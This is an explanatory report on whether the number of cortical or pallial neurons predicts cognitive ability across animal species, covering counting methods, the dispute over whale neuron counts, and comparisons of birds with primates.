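# Whether the number of neurons predicts intelligence across animal species

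## How neurons are counted and which animals have the most

Animal species differ greatly in how well they learn, plan and solve unfamiliar problems. Biologists have long looked for a measurable feature of the brain that would explain these differences, and for lack of a better measure they mostly used its size. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a neuroscientist at Vanderbilt University, proposes using the number of neurons, the cells that carry and process the brain's signals. For mammals, she uses the number in the cerebral cortex, the outer, layered part of the forebrain, which handles perception, planning and other higher functions. Birds have no such layered sheet, so the relevant number for them is the count in the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain in all vertebrates. The pallium includes the cortex in mammals and consists mostly of clusters of cells in birds. This report examines the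 claim that these neuron counts predict a species' cognitive ability better than brain size does.

Reliable neuron counts are recent. Textbooks long said that the human brain has 100 billion neurons. Herculano-Houzel (2009) recalled in *The Human Brain in Numbers* that when her laboratory asked senior neuroscientists in 2007 where the number came from, none could name a source. Her group counted about 86 billion.

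### Why brain size failed as a predictor

Brain size predicts cognitive ability reasonably well among primates, and a 2007 meta-analysis by Deaner and colleagues found it the best predictor in nonhuman primates. It is unreliable for comparing mammals from different orders, such as primates and rodents. Cows and horses have brains four to five times as large as a macaque's, yet macaques behave far more flexibly, though the evidence for that is largely anecdotal. The capybara, a rodent, has a 75 g brain but a much simpler range of behavior than the capuchin monkey, whose brain weighs 52 g. Some elephants and whales have brains several times the size of a human's.

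The usual repair was to correct for the body, since large animals tend to have large brains whatever their abilities. Harry Jerison's encephalization quotient (EQ), from 1973, is a species' brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for its body mass. With both masses in grams, the formula is:

EQ = brain mass ÷ (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

For a person of 65 kg (65,000 g), the expected brain mass is 0.12 × 65,000^(2/3), or about 194 g. A human brain weighs about 1,460 g, which gives an EQ of 7.5, the highest of any mammal.

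EQ ranks humans highest but gets other rankings wrong. Capuchins have much higher EQs than gorillas, although gorillas outrank them in cognitive performance. Herculano-Houzel also objects that the expected brain mass depends on which species are in the baseline. Compared with the primates in her own sample, the human brain is only 10 percent away from its expected mass. She infers that gorillas and orangutans have unusually large bodies for their brains, which makes humans look exceptional by comparison.

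### Two ways of counting

Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published the isotropic fractionator in 2005. Researchers using this method turn brain tissue into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei and count the nuclei in samples of it. Each cell has one nucleus, so the number of nuclei gives the number of cells. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, applied the method to a small baleen whale with a 2.7 kg brain. They cut the right half of the brain into blocks, 148 of them from the cortex, and ground each block in a detergent solution that breaks open the cells but leaves their nuclei whole.

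The researchers then stained the nuclei with a fluorescent dye that binds to DNA, shook the suspension to spread them evenly, and counted four tiny samples under a microscope, with 60 to 300 nuclei in each. To tell neurons from other cells they treated a further sample with an antibody against NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of neurons, and checked at least 500 nuclei for it. The number of neurons in a block follows by multiplication:

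neurons = nuclei per milliliter × milliliters of suspension × share of nuclei with NeuN

If a block yields 100 ml of suspension with a million nuclei per milliliter, and 5 percent of the nuclei carry NeuN, the block held 5 million neurons. Adding up the neurons in all the blocks and doubling the total gives the count for the whole brain. Grinding evens out differences in density between patches of tissue, but it also destroys the tissue, so researchers can't determine afterward which layer a neuron came from.

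The older method, stereology, keeps the tissue's structure intact and estimates the total from neurons counted in small sampled areas of thin slices. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, used it on ten long-finned pilot whales, which are large dolphins. They cut one hemisphere of each brain into slabs and estimated the volume of the cortex by laying a grid of points over them. They then took small bars of tissue at random from the slabs, cut a section 40 micrometers thick from each bar, and counted the neurons inside frames of known area and depth. They calculated density by dividing the number of neurons counted by the total volume of the frames. The average density was 30.9 million neurons per cubic centimeter and the average cortical volume was 1,209 cubic centimeters, which multiply to about 37 billion neurons. The team counted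 an average of 198 neurons per animal, so each counted neuron represented nearly 190 million in the estimate.

### Neuronal scaling rules

Counts across many species showed why brain size misleads. Within a group of related animals, brain mass and neuron number follow a power law, called a neuronal scaling rule, and the law differs between groups. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues use these two, where N is the number of cortical neurons and M the mass of the brain in grams:

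Primates: N = e^17.125 × M^0.933

Whales and even-toed ungulates: N = e^17.052 × M^0.600

The two equations give similar results for a one-gram brain, 27 and 25 million neurons, but differ more as brain mass increases. Doubling the mass multiplies the number of neurons by 1.9 in a primate but only 1.5 in an ungulate, because in most mammals the average neuron gets larger as neurons are added, while primate neurons stay small. At 1,460 g, the mass of a human brain, the primate equation gives 24.5 billion cortical neurons and the ungulate equation gives 2.0 billion.

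The actual human count is about 16 billion, so the primate rule overshoots by half. The rules are lines drawn through scattered points, and some species lie further from them than humans do. Raccoons have twice the neurons that the rule for nonprimates predicts, and the one brown bear counted so far had a quarter of the expected number in its cortex. Still, the rules explain why the capybara has only about 0.3 billion cortical neurons while the capuchin, with a smaller brain, has 1.1 billion.

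Neuron counts also vary with body size. In *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) calculate that body mass explains 78 to 82 percent of the variation among mammals in the number of neurons in the telencephalon, which is the pallium and the structures just beneath it. Among primates alone, it explains around 90 percent. The researchers suspect that larger bodies place extra demands on the forebrain. If so, part of a high neuron count has little to do with intelligence.

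Birds pack their neurons even more tightly than primates do. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz et al., 2016) reports that parrots and songbirds have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass, with a large share of them in the pallium. A blue-and-yellow macaw's brain weighs about 20 g. The primate rule predicts under half a billion cortical neurons for a brain that size, but the macaw has 1.9 billion neurons in its pallium, slightly more than a rhesus macaque has in its cortex.

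The bird figures in the table come from Olkowicz and colleagues. The mammal figures come from Herculano-Houzel's laboratory and its collaborators, except the chimpanzee figure, which Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues take from Miller and colleagues (2014).

| Animal | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cortex or pallium | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16.3 billion | Isotropic fractionator (stereology: 21–26 billion in cortex) |
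| Chimpanzee | – | 6–7 billion | Isotropic fractionator |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion | Isotropic fractionator, half of one brain |
| Minke whale | 57.5 billion | 3.2 billion | Isotropic fractionator, half of one brain (stereology: 12.8 billion in cortex) |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion | Isotropic fractionator |
| Rhesus macaque | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion | Isotropic fractionator |
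| Raven | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion | Isotropic fractionator |
| Dog | – | 0.43 billion | Isotropic fractionator |

### The elephant's cerebellum

The elephant has by far the most neurons in total. In Nautilus' *The Paradox of the Elephant Brain*, an excerpt from her 2016 book, Herculano-Houzel writes that a higher count in elephants than in humans would disprove her hypothesis that cognitive power comes with sheer numbers of neurons. The elephant had three times as many, but 98 percent of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain packed with small neurons, and the cortex held only 5.6 billion. She concluded that the number of neurons in the cortex limits cognitive power.

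She had expected humans to lead in the cortex in particular, so the hypothesis was not narrowed entirely as an afterthought. But the reasoning starts from the premise that humans are cleverer than elephants and then settles on the structure in which humans have more neurons. Because the cortical version of the claim was chosen partly to fit the elephant, the real support for it has to come from other species.

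Most mammals have about four cerebellar neurons for every cortical one, but the elephant has 45 and the minke whale 17. The brown bear has 37, mainly because its cortex has so few neurons. Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues propose that cerebellar neurons beyond the usual ratio serve sensation and movement and add nothing to cognition. In the elephant, they might control the trunk or handle communication by very low-pitched sound. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues suggest that the minke whale's extra neurons may be linked to the sounds it uses to navigate, but they are cautious because microbats that navigate by echo have the usual ratio.

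### The dispute over whales

Whales could refute the claim that neuron number predicts intelligence. In *Total neocortical cell number in the mysticete brain*, Eriksen and Pakkenberg (2007) used stereology to estimate that minke whales have 12.8 billion cortical neurons. The pilot whale's 37.2 billion is more than twice the human count in the table. In *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums*, Ridgway, Brownson and colleagues (2019) estimated about 43 billion for the killer whale, the highest figure for any mammal, by multiplying the neuron density at four sites by the area and thickness of the cortex. Mortensen and colleagues pointed out that if absolute neuron number determined cognitive rank, pilot whales should outrank every species studied, including humans. They acknowledged that nobody knows what pilot whales can do, but concluded that neuron counts are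 of limited value for comparing animals across orders.

The 2025 recount found 3.2 billion cortical neurons in the minke whale. This is a quarter of the earlier figure and close to the 2.9 billion that the ungulate rule predicts for its brain. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues used the same rule to predict 4.7 billion for the killer whale. By these figures, the large whales have more cortical neurons than monkeys but fewer than great apes.

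The critics attribute the high counts to undersampling. Eriksen and Pakkenberg examined 12 or 13 sections out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, which the critics calculate is less than one neuron per counting frame. Neuron density varied almost fourfold across the recounted cortex, so a few tiny samples could easily misrepresent the whole. The two methods gave much closer counts for the other cells in the minke whale's cortex, 98 billion and 133 billion. The critics say this is because those cells are so common that even a small frame contains many.

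Sparse random sampling can make an estimate too high or too low, so it does not explain why all the whale estimates are, according to the critics, too high. In the pilot whale study, the published frame size and density imply nearly three neurons per frame and about 70 frames per brain. At the density found in the recounted minke whale, those 70 frames would have held about 16 neurons in total, but the team counted 198. The estimates for all ten animals fell between 29 and 46 billion, and chance would not produce such a large excess in every animal. If the high counts are wrong, something systematic inflated them, perhaps unusually dense sampling sites or other cells mistaken for neurons, but the recount does not establish the cause.

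The critics' specific objection to the killer whale count is that Ridgway and colleagues took a simple average across the layers of the cortex, although the outermost layer is thick and nearly empty. The reported density of 16,270 neurons per cubic millimeter is indeed the simple mean of six layers that range from 494 to 37,165. Correcting the average would lower the total, but not to the predicted 4.7 billion. That would require an overall density below 2,000 neurons per cubic millimeter, and every layer except the outermost has more than 11,000.

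One check on the recount is also weak. The team was reassured that the whale's non-neuronal cells are as dense as in other mammals. But if the antibody had missed ten billion neurons, the procedure would have added them to the 133 billion non-neuronal cells, raising that total by about 7 percent, too little for this check to detect. In the recount's favor, the team counted the whole hemisphere, used a brain removed within an hour of death, and got a result in line with the whale's relatives on land. The two methods have agreed when researchers tried both on the same primate tissue with adequate sampling, but nobody has yet made that comparison with whale tissue.

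The minke result comes from only one animal, but individual variation of 20 to 50 percent could not explain a fourfold gap. Extending the result to other species is less certain. The minke is a baleen whale, while pilot whales and killer whales are toothed whales, whose line separated from the baleen whales about 30 million years ago. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues extend their result to toothed whales only as a working hypothesis. A finding by Ridgway and colleagues counts against it. Using the same method and sampling sites for both species, they measured a higher neuron density in the killer whale than in Cuvier's beaked whale, whose brain is a third as large. Even if both densities are inflated, the comparison suggests that brain mass alone does not determine the number of neurons in toothed whales.

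Herculano-Houzel has a stake in the outcome. She co-invented the counting method, had predicted low whale counts years earlier, and is a senior author of the recount, which states that the stereological figures, if true, would negate her hypothesis. She also edits the journal that published it, though the journal excluded her from the review and the decision. This does not make the count wrong, but replication by a laboratory without that stake would be very useful.

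In December 2025, the recount led Caspar and colleagues to retract their earlier argument that whales have more cortical neurons than humans but are not more intelligent. They still maintained that neuron counts are a noisy guide to cognition. The stereologists do not appear to have responded to the recount in print.

In her 2018 doctoral thesis, Avelino-de-Souza reported an isotropic fractionator count of 11.8 billion cortical neurons in a short-finned pilot whale. The 2025 paper predicts 3.0 billion for that species and lists no actual count. In an email quoted in Darwinian Conservatism's *Do the Large Cetacean Brains Deny the "Human Advantage"* (2026), Herculano-Houzel recalled that the brain had been in fixative for a very long time and its nuclei glowed on their own under the microscope, so the team could not be certain what fraction were neurons. That is a sound reason to distrust the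 figure, but it leaves toothed whales without any dependable count by this method. Her laboratory now has a better-preserved brain from a beluga, also a toothed whale, for which the ungulate rule predicts 2.7 billion cortical neurons.

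## Whether species with more cortical neurons do better on tests

A lion has about 545 million neurons in its cerebral cortex, while the blesbok, an antelope that lions hunt, has about 571 million. Herculano-Houzel had expected predators to need more neurons than their prey. But as she explained in Science News Explores' *Dog wins tally of nerve cells in the outer wrinkles*, neuron counts alone can't establish whether species with more neurons think better. That also requires measuring how well each species thinks, and researchers have no agreed way to do so.

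### How researchers score a species

The most direct approach is to give many species the same task. In *The evolution of self-control*, MacLean, Hare and colleagues (2014) tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. In the A-not-B task, an animal learned to find food in one place, then watched an experimenter move it to another. Searching the old place counted as an error. In the cylinder task, the animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube, then faced a transparent one. Reaching straight for the food and hitting the wall counted as an error. Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of a species' scores.

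A single task may not measure the ability it is named after. Self-control usually means giving up a small reward now for a larger one later, but these tasks only require an animal to hold back a movement. *The comparative science of “self-control”* argues that the results therefore offer no insight into how self-control evolved. Species also differ in how much they want the food and how easily they can reach around a tube.

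Another approach pools experiments that many laboratories have already done. The 2007 meta-analysis by Deaner and colleagues used results from tasks that included reversal learning, in which the rewarded object changes partway through, and delayed response, in which the animal must remember where food is. A statistical model estimated one general score for each genus from its results across tasks. Pooling makes the score less dependent on any one task, but the scores cover only primates kept in laboratories. A high score could also reflect better attention or memory during testing rather than better reasoning.

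The third approach uses behavior in the wild. Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) counted published reports of innovation, social learning, tool use, deception and the extraction of hidden food in 62 primate species. Species with many reports of one behavior tended to have many reports of the others, and the combined score correlated with brain volume and learning in captivity. Such counts avoid artificial tasks, but a rare or secretive species will have few reports even if it is clever. A species with a reliable food supply may also have little reason to try anything new.

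### Evidence for neuron counts

Herculano-Houzel (2017), in *Numbers of neurons as biological correlates of cognitive capability*, compared self-control scores from primates and birds with their neuron counts. Scores rose with the number of neurons in the cortex or pallium, and neuron number predicted them better than brain size did because of the birds. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these birds do as well as great apes on the cylinder task with much smaller brains. *Embodied (Embrained?) Cognitive Evolution, at Last!* (Herculano-Houzel, 2018) concludes that the absolute number of cortical neurons is the best predictor of cognitive differences between species.

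Elephants fit Herculano-Houzel's claim less well than she suggests. Asian elephants had the largest brains in the MacLean study and failed badly. In the Nautilus excerpt, Herculano-Houzel allows that they may not have cared about the food, but thinks it more likely that elephants have too few neurons in the prefrontal part of the cortex. The count for the whole cortex does not predict failure, since the African elephant has nearly as many cortical neurons as the chimpanzee and three times as many as the rhesus macaque. Her explanation therefore narrows the claim again, from the whole cortex to one region. The comparison is also indirect, because MacLean and colleagues tested Asian elephants and Herculano-Houzel's team counted neurons in an African one.

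The strongest evidence comes from wild birds. Sol and colleagues (2022) compared neuron counts made with the isotropic fractionator, covering 111 species from 24 families, with more than 4,400 reports of birds eating a new food or using a new feeding technique. The reports came from 204 ornithology journals published between 1960 and 2020, and each qualified if the observer described the behavior with words such as "novel" or "not noted before." The main analysis covered 99 species because it left out owls, which feed at night when few people see them. The researchers adjusted for how much each species had been studied, the size of its range, and whether it migrates or lives in cities or on islands.

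Bird species with more neurons in the pallium innovated more. The link was particularly clear for new techniques, which presumably demand more thought than trying a new food. It was weaker for neurons in the cerebellum and weakest for those in the brainstem, which has less to do with cognition. Species with more densely packed neurons innovated less, because larger brains have more neurons but pack them less densely.

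The same data bear on the old argument over absolute and relative brain size. The greater adjutant, a large stork, has the heaviest brain among 1,976 bird species, at about 34 g, but ranks 300th when brain size is adjusted for body size. Sol and colleagues found that pallial neuron number increases with both absolute and relative brain size. Together the two measures accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in pallial neuron number, but only 42 percent of the variation in brainstem neuron number. Neuron number leveled off among the largest brains, which fits the observation that ostriches and their relatives have big brains mainly because they have big bodies. These results support using neuron counts, but they give no reason to follow Herculano-Houzel's recommendation to discard relative brain size.

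*The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* (Bryer, Koopman and colleagues, 2022) found that the density of cortical neurons was among the strongest predictors of how precisely a species can compare quantities, while the number of cortical neurons was not. The paper combined 49 studies in which 672 animals from 33 bird and mammal species chose between quantities. It estimated each species' Weber fraction, the proportional difference an animal needs to tell two quantities apart reliably. An animal with a Weber fraction of 0.2 can distinguish 10 items from 12, while one with a Weber fraction of 0.5 needs a difference as large as 10 versus 15.

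This seems to contradict the bird study, in which neuron number predicted performance and density was related to it in the opposite direction. But Bryer and colleagues had actual neuron counts for only 12 species. For the other primates, they calculated the number of cortical neurons from brain mass, as 37.8 million × mass^0.891. On the logarithmic scale they used, these estimates are a linear function of brain mass, so they add no information to it. Their analysis is therefore a poor test of whether neuron number predicts performance better than brain size does. The density result avoids this problem but depends on very few species.

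### Evidence against a strong link

Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler (2020) gave three lemur species the Primate Cognition Test Battery, a set of physical and social problems that other researchers had given to monkeys and apes. If cortical neurons largely determined cognitive ability, the lemurs should have done much worse than the monkeys and apes. They did worse overall on the physical problems, such as keeping track of hidden food, but equally well on the social ones, and their average scores were no different on many individual tests. The three lemur species also did not differ from each other, although a ring-tailed lemur's brain is more than ten times as heavy as a mouse lemur's. The similarity among the lemurs could mean that brain size matters little, or that the battery is too coarse to detect real differences.

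Parrots have many pallial neurons and are among the best animals at waiting for a larger reward, but they did markedly worse than ravens and crows at reaching around the tube in the cylinder task. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?* raises two possible explanations. If the parrots' scores are sound, a high neuron count does not guarantee success at this task. If the task measures self-regulation poorly, the evidence from 2017 is somewhat weaker, since it relies on self-control tests of this kind.

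Barron and Mourmourakis (2024) object more broadly to treating neuron number as a general measure of cognitive capacity. They accept that it correlates with particular abilities but find the correlations very noisy, with extreme differences between groups of animals. The correlations also weaken as researchers include more kinds of animals, although a general measure should hold up best in such a wide comparison. They propose looking at how neurons connect, because in computer models adding a layer, adding a pathway and changing the pattern of connections each improve different abilities.

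Caspar and colleagues, who are also skeptical of neuron counts, object that Barron and Mourmourakis used problematic methods to reconstruct the counts for a considerable part of their data. Errors in those counts would make a real relationship harder to detect, so some of the noise may come from the estimates rather than from differences between the animals. The argument about connections does not depend on those estimates.

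### Relatedness and body size

Related species resemble each other because they share ancestors, so they are not independent tests of a theory. In the A-not-B task, for example, each animal chose among three cups and would find the food a third of the time by guessing. In a 2025 reanalysis, *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, only monkeys and apes scored above that level. Rodents, birds, and lemurs and their relatives did not. Monkeys and apes also have large brains, many cortical neurons, sharp daytime vision and nimble fingers, and any of these would correlate with the scores even if it had no effect on them.

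Phylogenetic correction addresses this by giving less weight to similarities that descent could explain. Bryer and colleagues built it into their model with this equation:

M = λV + (1 − λ)I

V holds the similarity that the family tree predicts between each pair of species, and I represents all species as independent. The model estimates λ from the data. λ is 0 if relatedness has no influence and 1 if species resemble each other as much as the tree predicts. The estimate was above zero, so an analysis that ignored relatedness would have overstated how much independent evidence the 33 species provide.

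MacLean and colleagues corrected for shared descent and still found a link between brain size and self-control among monkeys and apes, though not among other mammals. Herculano-Houzel's 2017 analysis did not make this correction, so shared descent could explain the correlation it found. She objects that researchers who compare brain sizes across groups treat the correction as sufficient, even though the relationship between brain size and neuron number differs between groups. That is a fair criticism of brain-size studies, but her own analysis still needs the correction. According to Caspar and colleagues, the bird innovation study is the only one so far to combine measured neuron counts with phylogenetic methods.

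Body mass is harder to separate from neuron number, because the two are so closely correlated in mammals, especially primates. Among birds, body mass explains 60 percent of the variation in telencephalic neuron number, and 88 percent among parrots and songbirds alone. Caspar and colleagues add that no species, not even humans or ravens, departs far from the number of neurons expected for its body mass within its own group. Male southern elephant seals are far heavier than females, and their brains average 1,431 g, compared with 899 g in females. A need for greater intelligence in males is unlikely to explain the difference.

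Herculano-Houzel replies that body size may be irrelevant to cognition, and that correcting for it adds noise and favors small animals. Her best examples compare different groups of animals. Large parrots and crows have roughly as many neurons as macaques and, in her view, similar cognitive abilities, which their much smaller bodies would not predict. Within primates, however, only about a tenth of the variation in neuron number is independent of body mass, so it is hard to separate the two as predictors of cognition.

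Sol and colleagues included body mass in their model and found that birds with more pallial neurons than expected for their size still innovated more, so body mass does not explain away the link in birds. No comparable analysis exists for mammals, the group for which Herculano-Houzel first made her claim. The bird result also suggests that surplus neurons matter, which is closer to Jerison's original idea behind EQ than to the view that body size is irrelevant.

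### The *Tyrannosaurus* dispute

In 2023 Herculano-Houzel estimated the neuron numbers of dinosaurs from the size of their brain cavities. On that basis she proposed that large predators such as *Tyrannosaurus rex* shared key cognitive features with monkeys and apes. Caspar and colleagues rejected this in 2024. They disputed the estimates because dinosaur brains may not have filled their cavities and nobody knows how densely the neurons were packed. They also argued that researchers could infer little about behavior even from an accurate count.

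Jensen and colleagues (2025) then criticized Caspar's team while agreeing with much of its conclusion. They consider the number of telencephalic neurons the best available brain-based guide to cognition in living birds and mammals, but think researchers cannot estimate it reliably for dinosaurs. In their reply, Caspar and colleagues point out that none of the 16 articles Jensen's team cited for the link between neuron number and cognition had examined neuron counts directly, and that most had emphasized relative measures of the brain.

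Part of the dispute is about how well a trend across species predicts the abilities of a single species. If neuron number and cognitive scores had a correlation of 0.7, which would be strong for this field, neuron number would account for 49 percent of the variation in scores. But using it to guess a single species' score would still produce errors 71 percent as large, on average, as guessing the overall mean every time. The elephant's failure and the parrots' trouble with the cylinder are examples of such errors. The uncertainty is greater still for *Tyrannosaurus*, because the trend comes from living animals and may not apply to a dinosaur. A large body is also some reason to expect many neurons without special intelligence.

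### Differences within a species

Comparing members of one species avoids most differences in anatomy and way of life. Logan, Avin and colleagues, in *Beyond Brain Size* (2018), recommend starting with such comparisons. If additional neurons improve cognition, individuals with more of them should tend to do better on tests.

The clearest support comes from guppies that researchers bred for large or small brains over five generations. In *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes in overall number of neurons* (2019), Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues counted the brain cells of 53 females. The large-brained fish had brains 15.4 percent heavier than those of the small-brained fish, with 11.9 percent more neurons overall and more in the telencephalon. In earlier experiments, large-brained fish from these lines were better at learning about number, finding their way through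 mazes and adjusting when a rewarded choice changed.

Because breeding produced the difference, this experiment is stronger evidence of cause than a comparison of species. But selecting for brain size also added other cells to the telencephalon and may have increased the number of connections. Marhounová and colleagues attribute the cognitive advantage to the extra neurons, but the experiment does not separate their effect from the effects of these other changes.

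Bryer and colleagues cite a study of mice in which neuron numbers in several brain regions did not predict how individuals did on a set of behavioral tests. They also describe a finding that the raccoons best at solving a puzzle box had more cells in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, although the extra cells may not have been neurons. Caspar and colleagues report a moderate link in humans between intelligence and indirect measures of neuron number, with marked differences between the sexes. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* reports that larger-brained dog breeds are better at holding back an action, but that finding concerns brain size, not neuron counts.

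Herculano-Houzel argues that weak results within a species do not count against her hypothesis. Neuron numbers vary far more between species than within them, so a real effect would be harder to detect among individuals. Brain mass and neuron number are also strongly related across species, but not among individual mice. This is a reasonable explanation for the mouse result, though the guppy lines differed in cognition with only a 12 percent difference in neurons.

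She also argues that neurons determine what a brain can do, and how much of that capability an animal develops depends on its experience. Two animals with the same number of neurons can therefore perform very differently. This complicates comparisons between species, because every test measures developed ability, and a laboratory monkey and a wild crow have had very different opportunities to learn.

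## Birds and primates compared at similar neuron counts

Birds offer the best natural test of whether the number of neurons matters more than their arrangement. Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 324 million years ago and have since evolved large forebrains independently. If a bird and a monkey with equal numbers of neurons have similar abilities, the arrangement can't matter very much. If one consistently does better, neuron counts are useful only for comparing animals with similar brains.

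### How the two designs differ

Most of the mammalian cortex is a sheet of six layers. Columns of neurons run through the layers, and long horizontal fibers connect distant parts of the sheet. According to Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose (2024), in *Why birds are smart*, this design lets the cortex combine an object's features into a single percept. One cluster in the bird pallium, the hyperpallium, corresponds to the region that became the cortex in mammals. Most of the other clusters lie in the dorsal ventricular ridge, which has no direct counterpart in mammals, and biologists disagree about which mammalian regions it is related to.

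Bird and mammal forebrains differ less than they seem to. The *NSF Workshop Report* describes evidence of layers and columns in the parts of the bird pallium that process the senses. Güntürkün and colleagues report that the connections within a pigeon's pallium form a network much like a mammal's, with specialized modules around a core of highly connected hubs. Birds and mammals also inherited the same basic spinal cord, hindbrain and midbrain, so comparing them tests only the effect of a different forebrain design.

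### The AI Impacts survey

*Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) compares two parrots with two monkeys. Tegan McCaslin did the research for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. Only five primates with known neuron counts fell within the range of birds, and three had few published reports on their behavior. That left the squirrel monkey, with 3.2 billion neurons in its whole brain, and the owl monkey, with 1.5 billion. McCaslin paired them with the blue-and-yellow macaw (3.1 billion) and the grey parrot (1.6 billion). The rook's neuron count matched the owl monkey's equally well, but the rook is a much more distant relative of the macaw than the grey parrot is. The two parrots diverged about 30 million years ago, as did the two monkeys.

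McCaslin searched English-language journals for reports of each animal's behavior. Reports were scarce, so the search included other species in the same genus. It excluded anything that involved training or contact with people, such as the experiments with Alex, a grey parrot that learned to name colors. McCaslin then summarized each animal's behavior by category and removed, where possible, details that would identify it as a bird or a primate. Raters scored the summaries in each category against each other for "cognitive complexity," a term McCaslin chose because "intelligence" has so many meanings. They also rated, from one to five, how much evidence of intelligence each category provided.

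A panel of six people, including McCaslin, who had written the summaries, took a long version of the survey with eight categories. They ranked the squirrel monkey first, the macaw a close second, the grey parrot third and the owl monkey last. After a trial with 12 online workers, McCaslin cut the survey to four categories: tool use, navigation and choice of shelter, social life, and care of young. Of the 104 online workers who took this version, McCaslin included in the analysis the 77 who understood the instructions well enough.

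The table gives the differences between their average scores. An asterisk marks a difference that would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. McCaslin found too little information on how owl monkeys care for their young to include them in that category.

| Category | Squirrel monkey minus owl monkey | Macaw minus grey parrot | Macaw minus squirrel monkey | Grey parrot minus owl monkey |
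|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +3.7* | +3.6* | −0.1 | No tool use found in either |
| Navigation and shelter | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0* | −1.0* |
| Social life | +0.6 | +0.5 | +0.8 | +0.9* |
| Care of young | – | −0.4 | −0.1 | – |

The two large-brained animals scored almost the same on tool use, and far above the small-brained ones. Birds did better on social life and primates on navigation, so neither group scored higher overall. Raters considered tool use the best evidence of intelligence, rating it 0.6 to 1.0 points above the other categories. When McCaslin weighted the scores by importance, the large-brained animals scored higher than the small-brained ones.

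The conclusion that more neurons go with more intelligent behavior, however, depends on a single category, tool use. In both the monkeys and the parrots, the smaller-brained animal scored slightly higher on navigation and slightly lower on social life, and none of these differences was statistically reliable.

Tool use is also the category most vulnerable to gaps in the record. McCaslin found no reports of wild owl monkeys or grey parrots using tools and treated the behavior as absent, so raters compared species with reported tool use to species with none. McCaslin acknowledges that this may have inflated the difference. Researchers have studied both animals less than squirrel monkeys in the wild, and much of the material on grey parrots came from two works by the same author. Grey parrots do use tools in captivity. They and owl monkeys are also warier of unfamiliar objects, which would make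 tool use rarer regardless of their ability.

The raters were not experts, and nobody has checked the method against species whose abilities are better known. McCaslin defends it by citing studies in which people's ratings of each other's intelligence correlated with test scores, at 0.6 for spouses and 0.38 for strangers who had watched a short video. But those people were rating other humans, after a lifetime of experience with them. Having many raters also doesn't make up for having only four genera. All 77 raters read about the same animals, so their agreement shows that the summaries gave a consistent impression, not that the pattern holds for other birds and primates.

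### The pairs were unequal in the pallium

McCaslin matched the animals by neurons in the whole brain, but the claim being tested is about neurons in the cortex or pallium. The two measures differ because most of a mammal's neurons are in the cerebellum, while parrots have 1.6 pallial neurons for every cerebellar one, according to *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit*. The parrots' pallial counts below come from Olkowicz and colleagues, and the monkeys' come from Herculano-Houzel's laboratory.

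| Animal | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cortex or pallium | Share in cortex or pallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 3.1 billion | 1.92 billion | 61% |
| Squirrel monkey | 3.2 billion | 1.34 billion | 41% |
| Grey parrot | 1.6 billion | 0.85 billion | 54% |
| Owl monkey | 1.5 billion | 0.44 billion | 30% |

The macaw has 43 percent more pallial neurons than the squirrel monkey, and the grey parrot has almost twice as many as the owl monkey. If pallial neurons were equally useful in birds and primates, the parrots should have outscored the monkeys in both pairs. They did so on social life but not on navigation or tool use. One possible interpretation is that primates get more out of each pallial neuron.

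The survey is too coarse to support that reading. In an earlier analysis of laboratory tests on primates, AI Impacts found that a twofold difference in neurons was about the smallest that reliably produced a difference in scores. Both parrots' advantages are smaller than that. The panel's ranking, in contrast, fits the pallial counts fairly well, since it put the grey parrot clearly above the owl monkey. A better test would compare animals with similar pallial counts. The kea, a New Zealand parrot with 1.28 billion pallial neurons, would match the squirrel monkey, and the Eurasian magpie, with 0.44 billion, would match the owl monkey.

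The counts are also uncertain because they come from two squirrel monkeys and one macaw. The two monkeys' brains averaged 30.2 g, while those of 216 others averaged 24.0 g, so a typical squirrel monkey probably has fewer neurons than the table shows.

In AI Impacts' *Primates vs birds*, McCaslin concludes that the data do not support the idea that one design is greatly superior, and that they "weakly" support similar abilities at similar neuron numbers. McCaslin adds that even proof that the two large-brained animals are smarter would not show that birds and primates have the same ability per neuron. The comparison also covers only small primates, because no bird brain has grown larger than theirs. Flight may have kept bird brains small, but the bird design may also work less well at larger sizes.

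### Ravens, parrots and pigeons on laboratory tests

Direct tests avoid the problem of judging animals from written summaries. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) gave eight hand-raised ravens an adapted version of the Primate Cognition Test Battery, which Fichtel and colleagues gave to lemurs. In the physical tasks, the ravens had to keep track of food while the experimenter swapped or rotated three cups, choose the larger of two amounts, or pick the cloth that would bring food within reach. The social tasks included following a person's gaze and using a pointing gesture to find food. The team tested the birds at 4, 8, 12 and 16 months and compared them with chimpanzees and orangutans that had taken the original battery.

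The ravens did about as well as the apes on tasks about quantities and about other individuals' attention and intentions. They did slightly worse on communication and on cause and effect, and clearly worse on the spatial tasks. They already scored as well at four months as they did at 16 months.

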